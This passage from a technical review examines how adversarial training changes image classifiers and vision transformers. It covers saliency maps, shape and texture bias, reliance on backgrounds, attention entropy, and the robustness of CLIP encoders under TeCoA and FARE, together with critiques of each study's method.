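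Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains the handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pattern to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

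The standard networks' maps marked places where the digit appears in other images, an error the researchers call feature leakage. When the researchers always put the digit in the top block, these maps marked only the digit. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified version of the task, an optimal one-layer network can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might appear.

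A network that scores each image by adding its five numbers shows how this happens. One number, the signal, is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and the other four are 0. The sum always gives the right answer, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four empty ones. But an attacker who can shift every number by 0.35 can lower a score of 1 to −0.75. Suppose the network instead ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 and counts only the amount by which a value falls outside that range. Shifts at the empty positions then have no effect, and lowering the signal from 1 to 0.65 still leaves a score of 0.30. The gradient is now 1 at the signal and 0 elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a one-layer network against attacks of this size, though they leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in general.

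A sparse saliency map therefore shows only that slightly changing most pixels would hardly affect the score. The other pixels may not lie on the object, and the network may still need the dark areas. Pooling neighbouring pixels before measuring sparsity gives some information about larger areas. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that links images with text, and found that CLIP's maps still differed from those of adversarially robust versions at coarse scales. But even a map that marks whole regions correctly can mislead in a comparison of two networks. On BlockMNIST, the maps suggest that adversarial training made the network use the digit instead of the pattern, but neither network had been using the pattern.

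## Behavioural tests of shape, object and background

Researchers found that the maps on BlockMNIST were misleading by deleting the pattern and checking whether the predictions changed. In similar tests on photographs, researchers alter one aspect of an image, such as the texture of its surfaces or the scene behind the object, and count how many predictions change. These tests show more directly than a heat map what a network relies on. Most of them suggest that adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape. Others suggest that it also makes them depend more on the background.

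### Stylised, saturated and shuffled photographs

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,600 photographs in 257 categories. For each dataset they trained nine networks against attacks of different kinds and strengths, and one network in the standard way. They also trained an "underfit" network on clean images, with clean accuracy about as low as that of the adversarially trained networks. This control separates the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy.

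They altered the test images in three ways:

- Stylising uses style transfer to replace the textures and keep the outlines.
- Saturation pushes every colour value towards 0 or 1, which removes fine gradations and keeps the contours.
- Patch-shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which keeps the textures and breaks up the shapes.

For a colour value v between 0 and 1, saturation at level p gives:

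½ + ½ × sign(2v − 1) × |2v − 1|^(2/p)

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at level 1024 it becomes 0.998.

None of the networks had trained on images altered in these ways. The table shows each network's clean accuracy and, of the Caltech-256 images it classified correctly when unaltered, how many it still classified correctly after alteration.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Stylised | Saturated, level 1024 | Shuffled, 2 by 2 | Shuffled, 4 by 4 |
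|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% | 51.5% |
| Standard, underfit | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, middle l2 budget | 69.8% | 21.6% | 49.3% | 63.4% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% | 20.1% |

The underfit network and the l2 network are the most useful pair to compare because their clean accuracies are almost equal. The l2 network kept about twice as many correct answers on stylised and saturated images, so low clean accuracy can't explain its advantage there. Low clean accuracy does explain part of the l2 network's lower score on shuffled images. With a 4-by-4 grid, the underfit network scored 18 points below the standard network, and the l2 network scored 11 points below the underfit one. On Tiny ImageNet with the same grid, underfitting lowered the score by about 1 point, while adversarial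 training with the middle l2 budget lowered it by about 9.

Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech-256 images by spatial frequency. When only broad patterns remained, the standard network kept 15.8% of its correct answers and an adversarially trained one kept 71.1%. When only fine detail remained, the standard network kept 16.5% and the adversarially trained one kept 3.6%. This agrees with the frequency experiments of Yin and colleagues, and suggests that "shape" in these results may partly mean any large, smooth pattern, whether or not it outlines an object.

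### Cat outlines with elephant skin

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran similar tests on three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using an l2 budget of 3. They began with the cue-conflict test, which uses images by Geirhos and colleagues that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The score is the number of predictions that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network classifies 200 such images as cats, 600 as elephants and 400 as something else, its shape score is 200/800, or 25%.

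For the other tests, Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network classified correctly. Each cell gives the standard network's result first and the adversarially trained network's second.

| Network | Shape score | Shuffled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4%, 65.3% | 34.6%, 16.9% | 6.3%, 9.1% | 20.1%, 35.3% | 7.7%, 9.3% |
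| GoogLeNet | 25.1%, 65.6% | 49.7%, 31.2% | 13.7%, 12.5% | 43.5%, 44.6% | 10.2%, 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2%, 70.4% | 58.0%, 34.5% | 10.7%, 15.6% | 17.0%, 53.9% | 4.0%, 22.3% |

The average shape score rose from 24.6% to 67.1%. According to the paper's text, the adversarially trained networks did better on all three kinds of image without normal textures. However, GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images. The gains also varied widely, with ResNet-50 gaining 37 points on black-and-white images and GoogLeNet only 1.

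Chen and colleagues tested whether a preference for shape depends on channels that detect whole objects. They used Network Dissection, which compares the places where a channel responds with hand-labelled regions in a large set of pictures, then labels the channel with the concept it overlaps most. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors for parts of objects. AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Its channels also responded to fewer different concepts, 22.4 on average instead of 26.1.

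They then switched off AlexNet's channels one at a time and counted how many shape-based and texture-based answers changed. In the standard network, the channels labelled as texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for texture-based answers as for shape-based ones. In the adversarially trained network, they mattered about equally for both. A network can therefore recognise shapes by combining simple detectors that are not specialised for shape.

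The filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet also became smoother, as measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Total variation fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. AlexNet's smoother first-layer filters blocked most of the Gaussian noise that the researchers added to the images. Smoothness could therefore plausibly explain the increase in AlexNet's shape score, but ResNet-50's shape score rose the most even though its total variation did not fall.

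### More architectures and a frequency explanation

In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) repeated the cue-conflict test with more perturbation budgets, both norms, and XCiT, a family of vision transformers. They also compared the networks with people on 17 sets of altered images. Their cue-conflict figures are lower than those of Chen and colleagues because they count every image, including those where the network's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

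| Network or observer | Clean accuracy | Cue conflict, shape | Silhouettes | Stylised | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.8% | 17.4% | 48.1% | 34.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, l2 budget 3 | 62.8% | 44.0% | 60.6% | 41.8% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity 4/255 | 63.9% | 43.1% | 58.8% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 82.0% | 25.6% | 61.9% | 57.8% | 98.9% |
| XCiT-S12, l-infinity 4/255 | 72.3% | 46.8% | 63.8% | 48.8% | 47.6% |
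| People | | 77.6% | 75.3% | 47.1% | 66.1% |

The choice of norm made little difference to the cue-conflict result, and the transformer's score also rose. Despite their higher shape scores, the networks did not handle altered images better in general. Averaged over all test sets, accuracy fell from 54.5% to about 53% for ResNet-50 and from 68.9% to 60.6% for the transformer. Accuracy fell most on images with changed contrast, as in earlier corruption tests.

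Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift by arguing that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail. Textures consist mostly of fine detail, while shapes depend on broad patterns, so the networks rely more on shape when classifying a cue-conflict image.

Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain everything. A network that ignores fine detail should do better on stylised images, because their textures are unreliable, yet the transformer did worse. The results of their low-pass test, which removes fine detail, are also hard to explain. ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changed (39.0% after standard training, and 40.3% or 38.5% after adversarial training), while the transformer's fell from 46.7% to 39.8%. Zhang and Zhu found a very large gain on their version of this test, but they counted only images the network had classified correctly before filtering.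 Gavrikov and colleagues counted all images and averaged over several filter strengths. The strength of the filter may also matter.

### A challenge to the cue-conflict test

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cue-conflict test is a poor measure of shape preference. Even people find many of its images hard to recognise by either shape or texture. The score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A higher score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising textures.

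Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Sensitivity is the average reciprocal rank of the correct category among all the network's categories. If a network ranks the correct category first, second and fourth on three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

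On the cue-conflict test, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s preferred shape significantly more than the standard network did, but on the new test there was no significant difference (p = 0.489). Shape sensitivity was 0.56 for the standard network, 0.67 with an l2 budget of 0.05 and 0.43 with an l2 budget of 5. All seven networks with an l2 budget of at least 0.5 or an l-infinity budget of at least 2/255 were less sensitive to shape than the standard network. They were also less sensitive to texture, so the ratio between the two sensitivities changed little.

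This is a serious objection to reading a cue-conflict score as an improvement in recognising shapes, but it doesn't establish that adversarial training has no effect on shape preference. Kim, Lee and colleagues assumed that there would be no effect, then treated their test's agreement with that assumption as evidence that the test works. Their average over 12 networks also combines small budgets, which mostly raised shape sensitivity, with large ones, which lowered it. In two separate studies, adversarially trained ResNet-50s recognised more silhouettes, which contain no texture, and this suggests that there is an effect.

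There is stronger evidence that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to texture than that it makes them more sensitive to shape. Adversarially trained networks usually keep more of their correct answers than standard networks when textures change, and they classify by texture less often when shape and texture conflict. Whether they recognise isolated shapes better than standard networks depends on the test images and the perturbation budget.

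### Noise on the object or on the background

Other tests examine where in the image a network finds the pattern it relies on, rather than what kind of pattern it is. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten categories, in which hired workers outlined every object. The outlines let the researchers add Gaussian noise to only the object (the foreground) or only the rest of the image (the background). If noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, the network is more sensitive to the object.

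The gap between the two accuracies is not enough to compare networks, because a network that resists noise well has little accuracy to lose in either region. The researchers therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible at that network's average accuracy. With a_fg as accuracy under foreground noise, a_bg as accuracy under background noise and ā as their average, relative foreground sensitivity is:

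RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Suppose a network is 80% accurate with noise on the background and 60% accurate with noise on the object. The average is 70%, and two accuracies with that average can differ by at most 60 points (100% and 40%). RFS is therefore 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A second network with accuracies of 60% and 50% has an RFS of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A third with 95% and 85% has the same 10-point gap as the second, but its RFS is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the network is more sensitive to the background.

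The researchers kept each network's learned features fixed and trained a new final layer for the ten categories. They tested seven noise levels, with ten random versions of each image at each level. Adversarially trained ResNets, all trained against l2 attacks, had the lowest RFS of any group, well below standard ResNets. The order of the groups was nearly the same when the noise had equal l2 length in both regions, so the different sizes of objects and backgrounds do not explain the order. In a separate test, the researchers painted the background grey, and adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a network trained without labels, lost the most accuracy.

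Grad-CAM did not show this difference. Its heat maps overlapped the outlined objects to a similar extent for every kind of network, including the adversarially trained ones. A researcher who used only heat maps would have concluded that adversarial training had no effect on reliance on the background.

Noise is an imperfect test of what a network relies on. A ResNet averages its last features over the whole image, so noise on the background can affect its prediction even if the network gets no useful information from the background. Replacing the background with a different real one avoids this problem.

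### Swapped backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five l-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another image in the same category in one version and from a random image in the other. Both versions contain the same kind of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on the usual link between object and background.

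Nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same architecture. Replacing same-category backgrounds with random ones reduced accuracy by 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. These are relative reductions, so a network with 80% accuracy on same-category backgrounds would lose about 15 percentage points at the first rate and 8 at the second.

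The Waterbirds dataset gave a similar result. It contains land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. The researchers trained a new final layer on these images and then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap between the two was larger for all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks than for the standard network. On both datasets, the gap mostly grew with the perturbation budget.

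The researchers also remeasured RFS, which fell as the l2 budget rose. The RIVAL10 study had found that the budget made little difference, but the newer result covers more budgets and is probably more reliable. Training with l2 perturbations also reduced sensitivity to the object on a similar measure covering all thousand ImageNet categories, but l-infinity training did not.

### Why the norm matters

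Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain the difference between the norms with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. Core features, such as those of the object, determine the right answer. Spurious features, such as those of the background, are only correlated with the core features. An attacker with budget ε can increase the size of any prediction error by ε times the dual norm of the weights θ. If the errors have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average squared error under attack is:

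σ² + 2 × √(2/π) × σ × ε‖θ‖_* + ε²‖θ‖_*²

Without an attack, only σ² remains, and the best model ignores the background. A smaller dual norm of the weights also helps when there is an attack, even if the model's ordinary errors grow a little. Which weights have a small dual norm depends on the kind of attack.

In a simple example, one object feature always equals the right answer, and one background feature almost always matches it in training. One model uses only the object feature, while another gives both features equal weight.

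| | Object only | Object and background |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Prediction when both features are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest shift from an l2 attack of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Largest shift from an l-infinity attack of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction when the background changes to −1 | 1 | 0 |

Spreading the weights reduces the damage from an l2 attack but not from an l-infinity attack, so using the background doesn't help against l-infinity attacks unless the background feature has larger values. If it is 3 when the object feature is 1, a weight of 1/6 gives it the same influence as before, and the largest shift an l-infinity attack can cause falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Training against l-infinity attacks then also leads the model to use the background. In both cases the model becomes harder to attack, but an unusual background is more likely to mislead it.

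The researchers use this to explain the mixed results for l-infinity networks. With ten very different categories, a background must change a lot before it resembles another category's background, so background features are effectively large, whereas a small change may be enough with a thousand categories. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure the size of the features. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features are completely separate and that training data are unlimited. It doesn't explain why some WideResNets with l-infinity training had smaller background gaps than the standard network.

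Another experiment shows that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to the red values for five of the categories and to the green values for the other five, with some exceptions. They then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way. The more reliable the link between tint and category, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. An attack with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can change a value by only about 0.03, which is too little to hide the tint. For the causal claim, this means that a network can become more robust by relying on something other than the object.

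### More shape and more background

The two sets of findings need not conflict, because the distinction between shape and texture is different from the one between object and background. Fur and feathers are textures on the object, and a coastline or a branch is a shape in the background. The RIVAL10 study found that networks used water and coasts to recognise ships, and twigs and branches to recognise birds.

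An invented example shows how both kinds of reliance can rise. Suppose the score for "bird" is the sum of four contributions:

| Source of evidence | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the bird | 2 | 3 |
| Texture of the feathers | 5 | 1 |
| Branches and broad areas of sky | 1 | 3 |
| Texture of the leaves | 2 | 0 |
| Share from shapes and broad patterns | 30% | 86% |
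| Share from the background | 30% | 43% |

The second network has lost most of the evidence from the feathers, which were on the object, and makes up for it partly with the outline and partly with the scene. Chen and colleagues found an increase in sky and ceiling detectors, which fits this account because skies and ceilings are usually background and have little fine detail. They do not draw this connection, and nobody has measured the four contributions in a real network.

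The shape tests also do not rule out greater reliance on the background. Patch-shuffling breaks up the layout of the scene as well as the object, so a network that used the position of the horizon would lose accuracy, as would one that used a bird's outline. Such a loss is evidence of reliance on large-scale structure, whether in the object or the background.

### Lower clean accuracy as an explanation

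The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% loss has only 56.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the standard network. A network that recognises objects poorly might use the background more for that reason alone. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports that earlier work on ImageNet-9 found that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds. The relative figure corrects for the weaker network having less accuracy to lose, but not for any effect of its low accuracy on how much it uses the background.

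Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tried to control for it by comparing two other test sets. ImageNet-C corrupts both objects and backgrounds but keeps their usual pairings, while ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual surroundings. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. This suggests that their weakness is specific to unusual surroundings, but ObjectNet also changes object rotation and viewpoint, so backgrounds may not be the only cause.

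The comparison between norms is better evidence. Training with l2 perturbations increased reliance on the background more, and more consistently, than l-infinity training, although the two sets of networks have similar clean accuracies at each step. For example, the ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget has 56.1% and the one with the largest l-infinity budget has 54.5%. If low clean accuracy alone caused the increase, both norms should have the same effect. The RIVAL10 study also shows that RFS can be much lower without a large drop in clean accuracy. Its adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a much lower RFS than the standard network, with 97.3% accuracy on the ten categories compared with 99.1%. An underfit standard network like Zhang and Zhu's would be a more direct control, but neither background study included one.

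Two more recent studies are relevant to this result, though neither repeats the comparison. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted the objects back at different sizes and positions. When a central object covered a quarter of the image, a standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 65.9% on the original background and 46.6% on a random one. When the object covered a sixteenth of the image, these accuracies were 38.6% and 8.7%. The measured reliance on backgrounds therefore depends heavily on the size of the test objects.

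The same experiment shows that higher clean accuracy doesn't always reduce reliance on the background. A ResNet-50 trained with more data augmentation had 80.3% clean accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. When the larger central object was placed on a random background, the network with more augmentation lost 38% of its accuracy and the ordinary network lost 29%.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, studied adversarially trained networks but did not compare their reliance on backgrounds with that of standard ones. They removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs in each ImageNet category. Accuracy fell in many categories, but in others it hardly changed or even rose. They also studied a variant of adversarial training that uses "inverse" examples, which are images altered to make the network more confident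 in the right answer. As the alterations became stronger, Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with the background, and the increase was larger for a network trained with inverse examples than for one trained with ordinary adversarial training. The accuracy result is more dependable than the Grad-CAM result, because Grad-CAM tracked background sensitivity poorly on RIVAL10. It indicates that an average background gap can hide differences between categories, since backgrounds help classification in some and mislead the network in others.

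## Measurements inside vision transformers

The behavioural tests measure only a network's answers. In a vision transformer, researchers can also read the attention weights in every layer and follow a prediction as it develops. Two 2026 studies did this. One fine-tuned a transformer on blurred or noisy photographs, the other examined transformers trained against attacks, and they found the main changes in different parts of the network.

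### Attention entropy

Attention entropy measures how widely the weights in a self-attention map are spread. With a_j as the weight on element j:

H = −Σ a_j × ln(a_j)

A transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches, and the class token makes 197 elements. If the attention weights are spread evenly, each is 1/197 and the entropy is ln 197, or 5.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even spread over 10 elements gives 2.30 nats, and putting all the weight on one element gives 0. Most real attention maps are uneven. If one patch has half the weight and the other 196 elements share the rest equally, the entropy is 3.33 nats, the same as for an even spread over 28 elements.

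Entropy does not depend on position, so ten equally weighted patches give 2.30 whether they lie on a panda or on the bamboo behind it. Gao and colleagues lose more information by averaging the entropy in each layer over 12 parallel attention units, called heads, and all 197 elements, which combines 2,364 sets of weights per image into one number. If attention becomes more concentrated in half the heads and more spread out in the other half, the average may not change.

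### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

Gao and colleagues started from ViT-B/16, a 12-layer transformer already trained on ImageNet. They applied three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise to 10,000 photographs, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each of the six resulting sets. These are the results for the original network and the three blur-tuned copies on 1,000 new blurred photographs:

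| Network | Accuracy | Right class in top 5 | Right class in top 10 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 5.4 points |
| Tuned on blur 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% | 4.6 points |
| Tuned on blur 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% | 5.4 points |
| Tuned on blur 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% | 5.5 points |

With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The gain of 10.4 points is therefore real, but the 0.9-point difference between the last two rows could be chance. Tuning on either blur or noise hardly improved accuracy on the other. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

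Gao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the networks more certain of the right answer, because top-1 accuracy rose more than top-10 accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence, since top-10 accuracy had less room to rise. Top-10 errors fell by about half (from 9.7% to 4.6%), while top-1 errors fell by 30%. The calibration error is better evidence. It measures the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, and it stayed near 5 points while top-1 accuracy rose by 10, so confidence very probably rose too.

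To see how predictions develop, they used the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. A transformer's last step turns the class token into a score for each class. The logit lens applies this step after every earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. On damaged images, the right class ranked first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned networks than in the original, and the effect was stronger for blur than for noise. All the networks gave the right class about the same probability in the first layers, but those tuned on the strongest damage gave it a higher probability than the others did in the middle to late layers.

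The scoring step is designed to read the last layer, so a low score at layer 6 may mean only that layer 6 stores the information in a different form. Fine-tuning could make the middle layers easier for this step to read without making the information available any sooner. The averages also cover only images for which a network reached the right class at some layer, and this set differs between networks. That difference probably doesn't explain the fine-tuned network's earlier average, because the extra images it gets right are likely to be hard ones, which would make its average later.

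### Features that hardly changed

The third instrument was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to rebuild the output accurately while leaving most features at zero. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on the second-to-last layer of each transformer, with 32 times as many features as the layer has dimensions (24,576 for ViT-B/16). They then compared the features of each clean patch with those of the same patch after blurring, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

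The similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original network and the one tuned on the strongest blur. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the accuracy gain may not depend on a fundamental change in what the network represents.

The measurement compares clean and blurred patches within each network, so it does not show whether the two networks have similar features. Suppose a clean patch activates features A, B and C equally in the original network, and its blurred copy activates A, B and D equally. The similarity is 2/3. If the clean patch activates P, Q and R equally in the fine-tuned network and the blurred one activates P, Q and S, the similarity is again 2/3, even if the two dictionaries have nothing in common. The result does suggest that fine-tuning did not bring the features of blurred patches closer to those of clean ones at this layer. If so, the accuracy gain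 must come from somewhere else, possibly the class token, which determines the prediction but is only one of 197 tokens.

### Two readings of the entropy result

Gao and colleagues calculated the difference in attention entropy between each clean image and its damaged copy, layer by layer, but they interpret the difference inconsistently. They first take a negative difference to mean that attention is more concentrated for the damaged image, which is correct if they subtracted the clean value from the damaged one. They then report that, for blur, the difference is highest in the original network, and infer that this network's attention is more concentrated for blurred images. That follows only if they subtracted the damaged value from the clean one. Their conclusion that fine-tuning on blur may help a network focus on more specific patches fits the first order of subtraction.

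Whether fine-tuning concentrated attention or spread it out depends on the order of subtraction. Suppose the entropy on clean images is 4.0 in both networks, and the difference is 0.3 in the original and 0.1 after fine-tuning. If the difference is blurred minus clean, the entropies on blurred images are 4.3 and 4.1, so fine-tuning concentrated attention. If it is clean minus blurred, they are 3.7 and 3.9, so fine-tuning spread attention out.

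The gap is smaller after fine-tuning under either definition, at least in the layers where it is positive. The safest reading is that blur disturbed the spread of attention less after fine-tuning. But the smaller gap could also reflect a change on clean images, because Gao and colleagues report only differences in entropy, not the entropies themselves. With noise, the original network stood out only around layers 2 to 5. They also describe comparing the attention weights on clean and damaged images directly, which would detect a change in where attention falls, but they report results only for entropy.

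The experiment also lacks a network fine-tuned on clean photographs, and ordinary fine-tuning changes attention entropy by itself. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned the transformer CLIP on unaltered satellite images and unaltered pet photographs, with five repetitions of every setting. On the satellite images, entropy rose by 1.8% at the lowest learning rate and fell by 4.0% at the highest, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Gao and colleagues also used. On the pet photographs, entropy in the last layer fell by 20% at that rate.

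Whether entropy rose also depended on the network. On satellite images, fine-tuning increased entropy in a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches, but in a version with 32-pixel patches entropy stayed nearly the same or fell slightly. Because fine-tuning alone can change entropy, a change after training on blurred images can't be attributed to the blur without a control. Xia measured the class token's attention on undamaged images, so these figures don't show how much of the blur result comes from fine-tuning alone.

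Adversarial training appears to widen attention. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find abnormal regions in images, including brain scans, with either adversarial or standard training. Adversarial training produced a higher "attention degree", the average number of elements that each element draws on in the last layer. When they sorted the scans into five groups by attention degree, attacks did less damage in the groups with higher degrees, in both networks. This is consistent with *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023), which links fragile attention under noise to patches that rely on only a few others.

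The comparison between groups of scans is a correlation, and a property of the scans, such as tumour size, could affect both quantities. Nafez and colleagues also argue mathematically that concentrated attention is easier to attack. They derive an upper limit on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, and show that this limit tends to be higher when attention is spread out. But a higher limit doesn't mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

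### CLIP, TeCoA and FARE

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned images. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. To classify an image, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the categories being used. The image encoders discussed here are vision transformers.

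Standard CLIP has no resistance to attacks. TeCoA, the first method for making it robust, is adversarial training of the image encoder on ImageNet in the usual form, with the similarities between image and text embeddings as the category scores. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that this fits the encoder to ImageNet's thousand categories and can distort its embeddings of everything else. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text. With φ as the encoder in training and φ₀ as a frozen copy of the original, its loss for an image x is:

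max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The perturbed image z must have nearly the same embedding as the clean image had in the original CLIP. The stability term in TRADES works similarly, except that TRADES compares two outputs of the network in training, while FARE compares against a fixed target. Both methods need only two passes through ImageNet, and Schlarmann and colleagues put the cost at about 0.2% of CLIP's original training. They trained and attacked the following encoders with an l-infinity budget of 4/255:

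| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet's labels, does better on ImageNet, while FARE keeps more accuracy on other datasets. Neither makes CLIP robust in general. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six such encoders on unaltered photographs that standard networks often misclassify, and on objects carrying a misleading written label. The robust encoders averaged 34.2% accuracy on the first test and 31.6% on the second, below standard CLIP on both.

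### Swapping layers between networks

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers responsible for this robustness. They first compared the layers of standard and robust encoders using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For n images, CKA builds an n-by-n table of how similar the images are to one another in a given layer, then compares the tables of two layers:

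CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH))

K and L are the two tables, H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. A transformer has an embedding layer, which converts patches into lists of numbers, and then a stack of blocks that each contain an attention step. The first block of the robust encoders did not resemble any part of standard CLIP, and standard CLIP's early blocks were most similar to the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders. Nie and colleagues conclude that ordinary feature extraction starts a few blocks later in the robust encoders. They hypothesise that this delay is connected to robustness, but CKA can't show whether it is.

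In their second experiment, they replaced standard CLIP's parts with FARE's one after another from the input upwards, which was possible because the encoders have the same architecture. They attacked each hybrid on Caltech-256 with a budget of 4/255. Standard CLIP had 0% accuracy under this attack. Replacing only the embedding layer raised accuracy to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention step raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining blocks added little. They found the same pattern on four other datasets and with TeCoA.

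Replacing one part of a network and measuring the effect on robustness gives much stronger evidence than comparing maps. Under this attack, the early parts are enough for most of the gain. The later blocks may also contribute, but the experiment can't rule this in or out because they were always replaced last. Swapping them in first would test whether they provide any protection by themselves.

On ImageNet, replacing the early parts raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy. On datasets of flowers, food and cars, replacing the deeper blocks lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since FARE and TeCoA trained the replacement blocks only on ImageNet.

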